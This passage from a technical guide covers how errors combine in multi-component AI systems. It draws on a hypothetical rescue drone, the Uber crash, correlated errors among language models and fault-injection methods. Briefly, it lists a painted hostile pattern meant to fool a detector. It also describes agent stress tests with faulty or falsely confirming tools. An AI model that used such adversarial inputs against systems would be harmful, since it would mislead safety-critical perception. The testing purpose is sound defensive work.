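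The classifying software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The path predictor used an object's class and its tracking history, meaning its previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the predictor ignored the history and treated the object as new. The recorded data show the effect:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
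| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

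She was walking across the road throughout, but the system did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. An STPA-style analysis works back from the unsafe action, which here is a failure to brake for someone who is crossing. The planner did not brake because the predictor's output showed her standing still or moving along the next lane, and the predictor lost her history whenever her class changed. Testing the classifier alone would have revealed a few wrong labels, while testing the predictor alone with steady labels might have found nothing wrong. An interface record of what happens to the history when a label changes would have exposed this loss.

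The discarded history was only part of the cause. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had a little history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane because it expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes. The NTSB also faults the system for never classifying her as a pedestrian and for being unable to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

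A map of this system should also include the link between the software and its human operator, and the link between Uber's radar and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. After detecting an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking at her phone, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off the factory-fitted braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. The two systems exchanged no messages, but they shared radio frequencies, and switching one off to avoid interference left the car without a backup.

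Uber later changed the radar frequency so that both systems could run, and changed the predictor to keep each object's history. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The revision changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the history helped.

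### Loops between organisations

The models in a system may belong to different organisations, none of which knows how all the models depend on one another. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response*, work through a flood scenario at UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data and AI initiative. An outside provider uses AI to select satellite images with little cloud. An analyst uses a second model to draw a flood map from the images, another team uses a third to find the people worst affected and plan a route, and a response team delivers the aid.

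Suppose the route model sends the response team to the wrong place. The team also has the flood map, blames it for the mistake, and sends a correction to the analyst. The analyst updates a flood model that was working properly, which makes the next flood map worse and gives the route planners poorer input. When the team later finds an error that does come from the flood map, it may report the error to the route planners instead. Each organisation has followed a sensible procedure for updating its own model, yet the whole chain gets worse. This hypothetical scenario shows how such a loop could arise, but not how often one does.

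A map should therefore record where corrections go as well as where outputs go. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz recommend that the network have an "owner" who is responsible for overseeing it, even without control of every part. They also want each organisation to tell the others which data and model versions it uses. The drone's makers need the same information on a smaller scale. If a package lands on bad ground because the planner used an old label, retraining the classifier could damage a model that was working correctly.

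### Links that form while the system runs

A map based on design documents can miss links between agents, because many appear only during a run, when an agent picks a source to search, calls a tool or hands part of its task to another agent. Conventional programs connect through a specification that a tester can read in advance, but the interface between agents, as Richard and colleagues point out, is whatever one agent produces and the next one interprets. In one of their scenarios, a country connects its own system to a coalition's shared software, which immediately makes the list of parts that testers certified out of date.

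An assessor can update the map using traces, which are time-stamped logs of the messages, tool calls and handovers in a run. The assessor runs typical missions, lists the links that appear in the traces and compares them with the map. Any link missing from the map needs an interface record or a rule that blocks it. The runs provide no evidence about mapped links that they did not use.

The log of a handover should show who gave what authority to whom, and the result. When an agent stores an item in memory, the log should include the item's source, because investigators may be unable to work it out later. Richard and colleagues report that developers seldom record this.

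Traces also do not show shared training data or radio interference, and a rare link may not form in the runs the assessor logs. Designers can reduce the problem by limiting agents to a list of permitted tools and partners. When the list changes, checking only the new addition is not enough, because "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" (Reid and colleagues, 2025, quoted by Richard and colleagues). The assessor should date the map, list the model versions it covers, and review it whenever an agent joins or the wiring changes.

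## Calculating how errors combine

The dependency map shows which errors could combine, and a calculation estimates how often they will. A team that calculates before it tests can see which combinations might break one of the drone's four limits and focus its test runs on them. Every method of calculation depends on an assumption about whether the models err on the same occasions, and this assumption often affects the result more than the error rates do.

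### Chains and backups

In a series arrangement, the result is right only if every part is right. In a redundant arrangement, one right part is enough. Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. The system's success rate then depends on how far their errors overlap:

| Overlap of errors | Both right (series) | At least one right (redundant) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
| Independent | 81% | 99% |
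| Complete | 90% | 90% |

Two models' errors are independent if a mistake by one leaves the other's error rate unchanged. If each model is right 90 per cent of the time, a chain of the two is then right 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the time. When the models tend to fail on the same cases, the chain is right more often than this, because two mistakes spoil one result instead of two. Shared errors make a backup model less useful, though, because it tends to fail on the cases the main model gets wrong.

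Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ err together:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. The joint rate, at which both models err, cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. For models that err 10 and 5 per cent of the time, the joint rate is 0.5 per cent if the errors are independent and can reach 5 per cent if they are correlated. A redundant pair fails at the joint rate, while a chain fails at p₁ + p₂ minus the joint rate.

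An assessor who applies the chain formula to a set of backups can mistake an increase in risk for an improvement. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) calculates a bound on the probability that three safety layers around an AI agent all work. As the rate at which any two layers fail together rises from 0.5 to 3 per cent, the bound improves from 0.785 to 0.860, but the paper warns that the real risk has gone up. If the layers are meant to catch one another's misses, the assessor needs to calculate the probability that all of them fail.

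### Conditional error tables and Bayesian networks

The series formula assumes that a single error spoils the result, but the drone's planner may cope with one bad input and fail on two. A conditional error table records how often a part errs for each combination of correct and incorrect inputs. Suppose the planner compares its two inputs before choosing a drop site, and proposes an unsafe site in 1 in 10,000 missions when the detector and the classifier are both right, 1 in 200 when one is wrong, and 1 in 4 when both are wrong. A team can fill in such a table by deliberately feeding the planner errors.

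The team also needs to know how often each combination occurs. A Bayesian network can supply this. It is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a conditional table for each item. Suppose fog affects 1 mission in 10 and misleads both image models:

| Weather | Share of missions | Detector wrong | Classifier wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
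| Fog | 10% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| All missions | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.41% |

The errors are independent within each kind of weather but not over all missions. Both models are wrong in 0.41 per cent of missions, nearly five times the 0.08 per cent from multiplying the two overall rates. Combining the 0.41 per cent with the planner's table gives about 1.4 missions with an unsafe proposal per 1,000, which is over the limit of 1. An assessor who multiplied the overall rates would get 0.6 per 1,000 and pass the drone.

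If the assessor leaves out a shared cause of error, such as low sun that misleads both models, the errors will coincide more often than the network predicts. A standard network also cannot contain loops. To include the loop through the drone's route, the assessor has to draw the mission as a series of time steps, in which the route at one step affects the images at the next.

### The detector over five frames

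Suppose a person stays in view for five frames, and the drone misses them only if the detector misses them in all five. The detector misses the person in 2 per cent of frames in clear air and 5 per cent in fog. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in all five frames is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, in clear air and 0.05⁵, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, in fog. Fog makes a miss about 98 times as likely, but the drone still misses only about 3 people in 10 million passes.

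Misses in consecutive frames are unlikely to be independent, because someone lying under a tree in one frame is still under it in the next. Suppose instead that after each miss the detector has a 0.8 probability of missing again. The probability of missing the person is the per-frame rate times 0.8⁴, which is 0.82 per cent in clear air and 2.05 per cent in fog. The risk grows only 2.5-fold this time, but it rises above the drone's limit of 1 in 100. A small relative increase can therefore matter more than a large one that leaves the risk negligible. Neither result reproduces LatticeFlow's 150-fold claim.

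By the same formula, if the drone misses 5 per cent of frames, it meets its limit only if the probability of a repeated miss stays below about 0.67. The team would learn more by measuring that probability in fog than by refining the 5 per cent estimate. The calculation above assumed a probability of 0.8 in both kinds of weather, but fog may well make repeated misses more likely. If the probability were 0.9 in fog, the drone would miss 3.3 per cent of people there.

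### Two detectors and a common cause

A second detector is an obvious safeguard. Suppose two detectors each miss a person in 5 per cent of passes, and the drone responds if either reports someone. If the misses are independent, both miss the person in 0.25 per cent of passes, which is well within the limit.

Engineers often allow for common causes with the beta-factor model. It splits each part's failures into a shared fraction, β, and a remainder that it treats as independent:

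joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If one fifth of each detector's misses are shared, the shared part is 1 per cent and the independent part is 4 per cent squared, or 0.16 per cent. The pair misses 1.16 per cent of people, which exceeds the limit. In the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19, which an assessor might dismiss as weak.

Adding a third detector of the same kind would lower the rate only to 1.01 per cent, and no number of further detectors would bring it below 1 per cent, because the model includes a shared cause that makes them all fail at once. Extra detectors also produce more false alarms. The drone responds to either detector, so one false report of a boulder is enough to mislead it, and false alarms add up as errors do in a chain.

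### Separate teams, shared mistakes

The value of β is hard to guess. Developers once hoped to keep it near zero by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would then vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which judged from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

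Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from both universities shared faults, so separating the teams had not made their failures independent.

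Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one small application and did not show that voting was useless. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared faults.

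*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 69 combinations of agent system, language model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification.

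Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have averaged fewer than one failure each. An assessor who assumed independence would have correctly expected voting to help, but would have underestimated the average number of failures per group by a factor of several hundred.

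### Correlated errors in language models

Language models share much of their training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. On the test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models carried as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

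A group's vote can be less accurate than its best member because the models share errors, or because weaker models outvote a stronger one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models and found that this outvoting made the vote less accurate, on average, than the best member.

Chen also shows that the correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often a larger group fails together. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with any two of them erring independently. All three are never wrong together if the number of wrong models is always even, but they are wrong together a quarter of the time if that number is always odd. Every pair behaves the same way in both cases. When Chen gave 330 hard mathematics questions to 67 models, all of them failed on 17 questions, or 5.2 per cent,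 while estimates based on pairwise correlations predicted a little over 2 per cent. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. An assessor with three or more redundant models should therefore count joint failures directly.

The format of the test also matters. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions twice, first as multiple choice and then with written answers. At least one model answered each multiple-choice question correctly, but when the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. A multiple-choice test of the components could therefore hide a shared failure that appears when the models work in a real system.

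Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to judge whether statements were true. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. In the formula, the joint rate depends on each model's accuracy as well as the correlation, so a more accurate checker from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

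If a team has no measurements, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) suggests a cautious default of treating checkers from one model family as highly correlated, or even as always failing together. Under the second assumption, an additional checker from that family gets no credit, which gives its supplier a reason to provide evidence.

### Following errors through time

The calculations so far leave out when errors happen and how long their effects last. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, include both in a model of driving systems that work in stages. In their main example, one detector works on camera images and another on laser scans, and both feed a stage that locates objects on the road. Pan and colleagues distinguish primary errors, which a module makes by itself, from propagated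 errors, which bad input triggers. A module's error rate at any moment is

error rate = λ + the sum, over earlier upstream errors, of αe^(−β × time since that error)

Here λ is the rate of primary errors, α is the strength of propagation, and β is the speed at which the effect fades (not the shared fraction in the beta-factor model). Each upstream error causes α/β downstream errors on average. If α were 0.6 per second and β were 2 per second, ten upstream errors would cause about three downstream errors, most within a second. Logs do not record whether an error is primary or propagated, so the fitting procedure estimates the probability that each error came from each earlier one, updates λ, α and β, and repeats until the values settle.

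Pan and colleagues assume that errors pass to a stage only from the one immediately before it, that primary errors occur at a constant rate, and that parallel modules err independently once the weather is known. They also assume that an error's effects fade, which is reasonable for a car that constantly receives new images but fails for the drone's record of finished strips, where a wrong entry persists.

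To test the model, the researchers injected detection errors into a driving simulator, with 30 runs of 200 seconds in each of seven scenarios. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. The model did about as well as older reliability models when errors arrived steadily, and much better when they came in bursts. In those runs, the last 20 seconds fell inside a burst, and models that average over the whole run tend to underestimate errors during a burst. The model predicted error counts rather than crashes, so relating its predictions to a mission objective would require a further step.

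Markov models describe recovery as well as failure. The system moves between a few states at fixed rates, and its next move depends only on its current state. The five-frame calculation with a repeat probability of 0.8 was a small example. *Markov's Models of AI Systems Availability Considering Re-learning Processes*, by Kharchenko, Ponochovnyi and Zemlianko, uses four states for a whole AI system: fully working, partly working, failed and retraining. With the rates chosen in the paper, the system is fully working 82.5 per cent of the time, partly working 6.9 per cent, failed 2.7 per cent and retraining 7.9 per cent. Its availability, the share of time in which it works fully or partly, is 0.893.

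Retraining can also change the error rates. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) calls AI systems "better than new" because each release should outperform the last. When Kharchenko and colleagues let retraining slow the system's deterioration, availability rose slightly, to 0.899.

They conclude that retraining is the main limit on availability, but this depends on an apparent mismatch of units. They describe their planned-retraining rate of 0.033 as once a month, but their repair rates are per hour, and 0.033 per hour is once every 30 hours. With monthly retraining, the same equations give an availability of about 0.94. They also model only systems without redundancy and leave common causes of failure to future work.

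Availability alone cannot show whether the drone meets its limit on breaks in the search. If the drone recovers from a frozen detector in one minute on average, and the recovery rate is constant, about 5 per cent of freezes will last longer than the permitted three minutes, however rarely the detector freezes.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, use a Markov model with an absorbing state, one that the system can enter but never leave. The absorbing state here is a catastrophe. They trace one failure path through the system, such as a corrupted sensor reading that delays a robot's decision and leads to a collision. The risk score for the path multiplies the threat's frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity and amplification, and divides the result by the effectiveness of the controls:

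control effectiveness = probability of catastrophe without the controls ÷ probability with them

In the warehouse-robot example, the assumed rates imply that the controls cut the probability of a catastrophe occurring within 0.75 seconds from about 77 to 51 per cent, an effectiveness of 1.53. The theorem proves that any valid path with a value for each factor has a well-defined score, and that the same formula applies to both a robot and a banking agent. It does not prove that the score is accurate, and Karim and colleagues say their scores are for comparison, not estimates of actual losses.

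The theorem covers one path at a time and does not yet extend to controls that overlap. Suppose two controls each halve the probability of catastrophe. If they fail independently, together they cut it to a quarter of its original value. If both rely on the same camera and fail on the same occasions, they cut it only to half, and an assessor who multiplied their benefits would understate the risk by a factor of two. The drone's detector and classifier share a camera, so an assessor would have to model them jointly.

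### Checking a calculation against whole-system runs

A calculation deserves trust when it predicts runs that the team did not use to build it. The team should write down the predicted number of failures, run the connected system under the conditions that the calculation assumed, and compare. Knight and Leveson's test statistic suits this purpose:

z = (observed failures − nP) ÷ √(nP(1 − P))

Here n is the number of runs and P is the predicted probability of failure in each. Suppose the team simulates 2,000 separate passes in clear air. With a repeat probability of 0.8, the calculation predicts about 16 missed people, give or take 4. If the drone misses 30, z is about 3.4, and the calculation is almost certainly too optimistic. The version that assumes independent errors predicts practically no misses in 2,000 passes, so even one would be strong evidence against it.

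A total can be correct only because two mistakes cancel out, such as a miss rate that is too high and a repeat probability that is too low. The team should therefore also compare the intermediate quantities: how often the detector misses a frame, how long its runs of misses last, and how often both image models are wrong at once. It should compare them separately for each condition, because the dependence between errors can change with the task. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use computers, measures how much more likely a second check is to fail once one has failed. For most models, failures tended to occur together on easy tasks but were close to independent on hard ones.

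Even without labelled answers, a team can find some of the errors that language models share. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two opposite statements, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they share an error. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where models consistently accept only the false statement.

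If the prediction fails, the team should check its map for a missing link or common cause before adjusting any numbers. It then needs new runs to test the revised calculation, because a calculation tuned to the old runs will fit them even if it is wrong.

Some calculated failure rates are too low to check by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates. At a miss rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, the drone's team would need more than 300 million passes to expect a single miss. The team can instead assume that the errors overlap completely. Two detectors that each miss 0.8 per cent of people would still meet the limit of 1 in 100, so the team would not need to measure their overlap. If each detector misses 5 per cent, the team must either measure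 the overlap or claim a combined miss rate no better than 5 per cent.

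## Choosing disruptions and injecting them

The calculations described so far include only the causes of failure that the assessor thought of. Fault injection means deliberately introducing an error or failure and recording how the connected system actually responds. The results depend on which disruptions the assessor chooses, and they are invalid if a disruption never reaches its target.

### Eight kinds of disruption

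Most disruptions belong to one of eight kinds. For each one, the tester sets a place, a size, a start, a duration and a recurrence (how often it returns). The settings below are illustrations for the search drone:

| Disruption | Place | Size | Start and duration | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the environment: fog | In front of the camera | Visibility of 60 metres | Minute 5, for 8 minutes | Once |
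| Sensor fault: frozen camera | Camera output | Same image repeated | Minute 8, for 30 seconds | Twice |
| Misprediction: boulder marked as a person | Detector to planner | One false person, score 0.55 | First sight of the boulder, for five frames | At every boulder |
| Outage: classifier stops | Classifier | No output | Minute 3, to the end | Once |
| Partial message: labels missing | Classifier to planner | 1 map square in 4 | Minute 6, for 2 minutes | Every 5 minutes |
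| Overload: too many requests | Operator's queue | 20 drones instead of 2 | Minute 5, for 15 minutes | Once |
| Changed version: scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 | Detector | Every score | Before take-off, whole mission | Every mission until someone notices |
| Hostile input: painted pattern | A roof | 2 metres wide | While the roof is in view | Every pass |

Changing one setting of a disruption can turn a pass into a failure. A ten-second camera freeze leaves a small gap in the drone's search, but a four-minute freeze exceeds the three-minute limit on breaks. Hostile inputs need harsher settings than natural ones because an attacker can choose the worst place and time. Injected mispredictions should follow the pattern of the model's real errors, such as runs of misses in consecutive frames.

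The tester should also decide how easy a fault is to detect. PX4's *System Failure Injection*, the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, lists sensor faults such as "off" (no readings), "stuck" (one repeated value), "garbage" (random noise), "wrong" (false but plausible values) and "drift" (values that move steadily away from the truth). For motors, "off" informs the flight software of the failure so that it can compensate with the other motors, while "wrong" stops the motor without informing the software. A team that tests only "off" for motors learns how well the drone responds to a failure it has already detected, but not whether it would detect one.

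Some faults last for a whole run. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), lists radiation and electromagnetic interference among the physical causes of damage to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. To imitate such damage, the experiments in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flip two bits in one weight and leave them flipped, so the agent uses the damaged model at every later step. Each task is run 15 to 25 times with the damage and 8 to 13 times without it.

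### Where the list comes from

Testers can draw many of the disruptions from the dependency map. Every interface record describes what the receiver does when data fail to arrive, and the tester can check each description by withholding the data. Every shared part, such as the drone's camera, is a candidate for a common-cause test. Experts add events that are not on the map. For example, a rescue pilot may know that fog fills one valley every morning, and a security specialist may know how to fool a detector.

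Past incidents show what people failed to foresee. Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports, 97 from 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted an engineer on call. They sorted the reports into 23 failure modes in five groups: retrieval (38 incidents), text generation (31), tools (29), coordination of the parts ("orchestration", 28), and data exchange between them ("integration", 24). They name only 15 of the 23 modes, three in each group.

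In one incident involving a changed model version, a scheduled job replaced the model that turns documents into numbers but not the matching model for users' questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, yet the system kept returning the usual number of documents. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. To reproduce this kind of failure, Paul and Nandy swapped the same sort of model in a test system without announcing the change.

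Silent failures like this one made up 51 per cent of the incidents and took an average of 4.2 days to detect. An hour-long test cannot reproduce that delay, but it can show whether any alarm responds to the fault.

The catalogue is incomplete. The company reports come from a few organisations, and Paul and Nandy excluded cloud outages and other external failures unless the system's design had made them worse. An assessor who copied the catalogue would probably test too few supplier outages. The shares are calculated from reported incidents, so they do not give the probability that a particular system will fail in a particular way.

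At least one of the anecdotes is doubtful. In it, a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programming languages, which failed a check for exact equality and dropped 23 per cent of the results. In standard double precision, which both languages normally use for decimals, these two values are the same number, so the check could not have distinguished them. The incident may have had another cause. The assessor should try to reproduce an anecdote before building a test on it.

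### One event, many units

A list of disruptions drawn up for one drone will miss events that affect many drones at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city and stalled Waymo's robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

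The trouble took hours to develop. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had encountered dark signals from about noon without notable problems. But requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though not all were at dark signals. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of the stops.

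The city's account is harsher. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a city official says that dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

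Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have found nothing wrong, and a test of the whole fleet might also have found nothing if it ended after an hour. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often.

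The drone's makers could run into the same problem. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones and takes 30 seconds to answer each request, and each drone hovers until it gets an answer. If each drone asks for help about once every 20 minutes, the operator is busy about half the time. If fog makes every drone ask after 200 seconds of flying, the operator needs 10 minutes to answer all 20, so each drone flies for 200 seconds and then hovers for 400, which exceeds the three-minute limit on breaks. A single drone in the same fog would wait only 30 seconds, so the test needs to include the whole fleet and the operator.

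### Single disruptions, combinations and sequences

Testing one disruption at a time is a sensible way to start, because the tester can attribute any effect to that disruption. But single tests miss cases in which one disruption removes the protection against another. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With eight disruptions at three sizes each, there are 24 single tests, 252 pairs and 1,512 groups of three.

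The dependency map helps narrow the choice of disruptions. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier technique called lineage-driven fault injection, which targets the dependencies whose loss is most likely to spoil the result. A tester might pair a failure of the drone's satellite receiver with fog, because the drone can also use its camera to work out its position, and fog makes the camera less useful. Pairs of disruptions with a common cause also deserve priority.

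The order of disruptions also matters. A drone may recover from one bank of fog by flying slowly and repeating strips, which drains the battery. If a second bank arrives ten minutes later, the same response may leave too little charge to finish the search. Tests that start with a full battery and include only one disruption would not reveal this.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a test suite for AI agents that use tools, includes both single and mixed faults. It wraps each tool in code that either passes a call through or randomly injects a fault, such as a timeout, a truncated answer or a rate limit (a refusal because the agent has made too many requests). Each call has a 7.5, 17.5 or 27.5 per cent chance of a fault, depending on the intensity level. A separate program checks the final state, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking, so the score does not depend on how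 the agent describes its work.

At the middle level, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts alone, 78 with partial answers alone, 75 with rate limits alone and 77 with a mixture. The mixture did less harm than rate limits alone, though the difference is only two runs. Gupta suggests that variety may help agents adapt. A simpler explanation is that the mixture replaced some of the rate limits with milder faults while keeping the overall fault rate the same. To test a combination, the tester has to add a second fault without reducing the first.

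ReliabilityBench also combines faults with reworded instructions, and Gupta reports that the success rate fell from 96.9 per cent to 84.0 per cent when the tests combined the two. The tests covered single agents built on models from 2024, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

### Searching for failures

Software can search for damaging disturbances that nobody on the team has imagined. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding a disturbance that makes a system violate a stated requirement. An algorithm proposes a series of disturbances, runs them in a simulator, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next series.

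The score should measure how close the system came to failing. For the drone's three-minute limit on breaks in the search, a suitable score is three minutes minus the longest break. If gusty wind causes a two-minute break, the score is one minute, and the algorithm tries similar winds to see whether the score falls further. A negative score means the system failed. With only "pass" or "fail" as a score, the algorithm could not favor gusts that nearly caused a failure over gusts that had no effect.

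Searching for sequences of disturbances is much harder than searching for single ones, as Stanford AI Lab points out in its introduction to the subject. If the wind can take any of five settings each minute for 20 minutes, there are about 95 trillion sequences. The algorithm may also find failures that depend on impossible conditions, such as fog that clears and returns every second. The tester can forbid these conditions, or subtract points for unlikely ones so that the algorithm prefers more probable failures.

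A failure found in this way shows that the system can fail, but not how often it will. Suppose fog and a long message delay coincide in 1 mission in 2,000, and a tester devotes 500 of 1,000 simulated missions to that combination. The drone fails in 90 of those 500 missions, or 18 per cent, and in none of the others, so it fails in 9 per cent of all the simulated missions. In service, the combination would occur in 50 of every 100,000 missions and cause failures in 18 per cent of them, which is 9 missions.

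This correction is a simple form of importance sampling, in which the tester runs rare conditions more often than they occur in service and then gives those runs less weight. It works only if the tester knows how often each condition occurs in service and how often the test included it. Testers usually estimate the frequencies in service from real-world data or expert knowledge, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). An algorithm that only searches for ever lower scores does not sample conditions at known rates, so the tester cannot correct its share of failed runs this way. If it finds no failure, the system may still fail in conditions the algorithm never tried.

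### The injection procedure

The tester begins with a control run, which uses the same test equipment but has no fault. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a program intercepts messages between AI agents in every run but passes them on unchanged in control runs, so any slowdown caused by the interception affects runs with and without the fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects a fault into a task only if the agent has already completed that task without one. This makes it easier to attribute a failure to the fault, but the results apply only to tasks the agent could already do.

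Next, the tester alters only one interface. The fault should enter at the interface under study, because a fault introduced further away may change form before it arrives. When Zhou and colleagues added a fixed delay to a network, the receiving agent got a late message in 58.3 per cent of runs and a timeout in the other 41.7 per cent. They also avoided disrupting the initial message that assigns the task, because losing it can prevent the agents from starting.

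The tester then confirms that the fault reached its target. Zhou and colleagues compared each message as sent with the message as delivered and found that 15,882 of 16,200 planned faults had arrived. In the other 318 runs, the system had stopped before it reached the chosen message. A team should not count such runs as successes or failures under the fault, but should still report them, because stopping early may itself be a problem. A study by He and colleagues confirmed delivery in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

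PX4 may accept a command to inject a fault that the simulator in use cannot apply, in which case the drone flies normally and appears to have withstood the fault. A fault that does take effect may still differ from the one the tester intended. For example, PX4's "wrong" setting for satellite positioning changes the reported signal quality and whether the receiver reports jamming, but leaves the position correct, so testers cannot use it to see how a drone copes with a false position.

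After the fault is delivered, the tester records each change it may have caused and when the change occurred. The timing affects how a failure should be interpreted. In one of the SSCBench tests, an airline's booking tool confirms a change that it has not made. Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 runs in the main analysis. Only 17 of these runs show agents disregarding evidence against it that they had already received. In 27 the evidence came too late, and in 57 it never came.

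*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool for making this kind of record. The user first runs a team of agents normally, then repeats the task with a fault in a message, a tool call or a call to a language model. For example, the tool can delay, drop or truncate a message, or make a model call time out. It marks the fault in the same trace as the agents' steps, so the normal and faulty runs have the same layout. It does not yet compare the two runs automatically.

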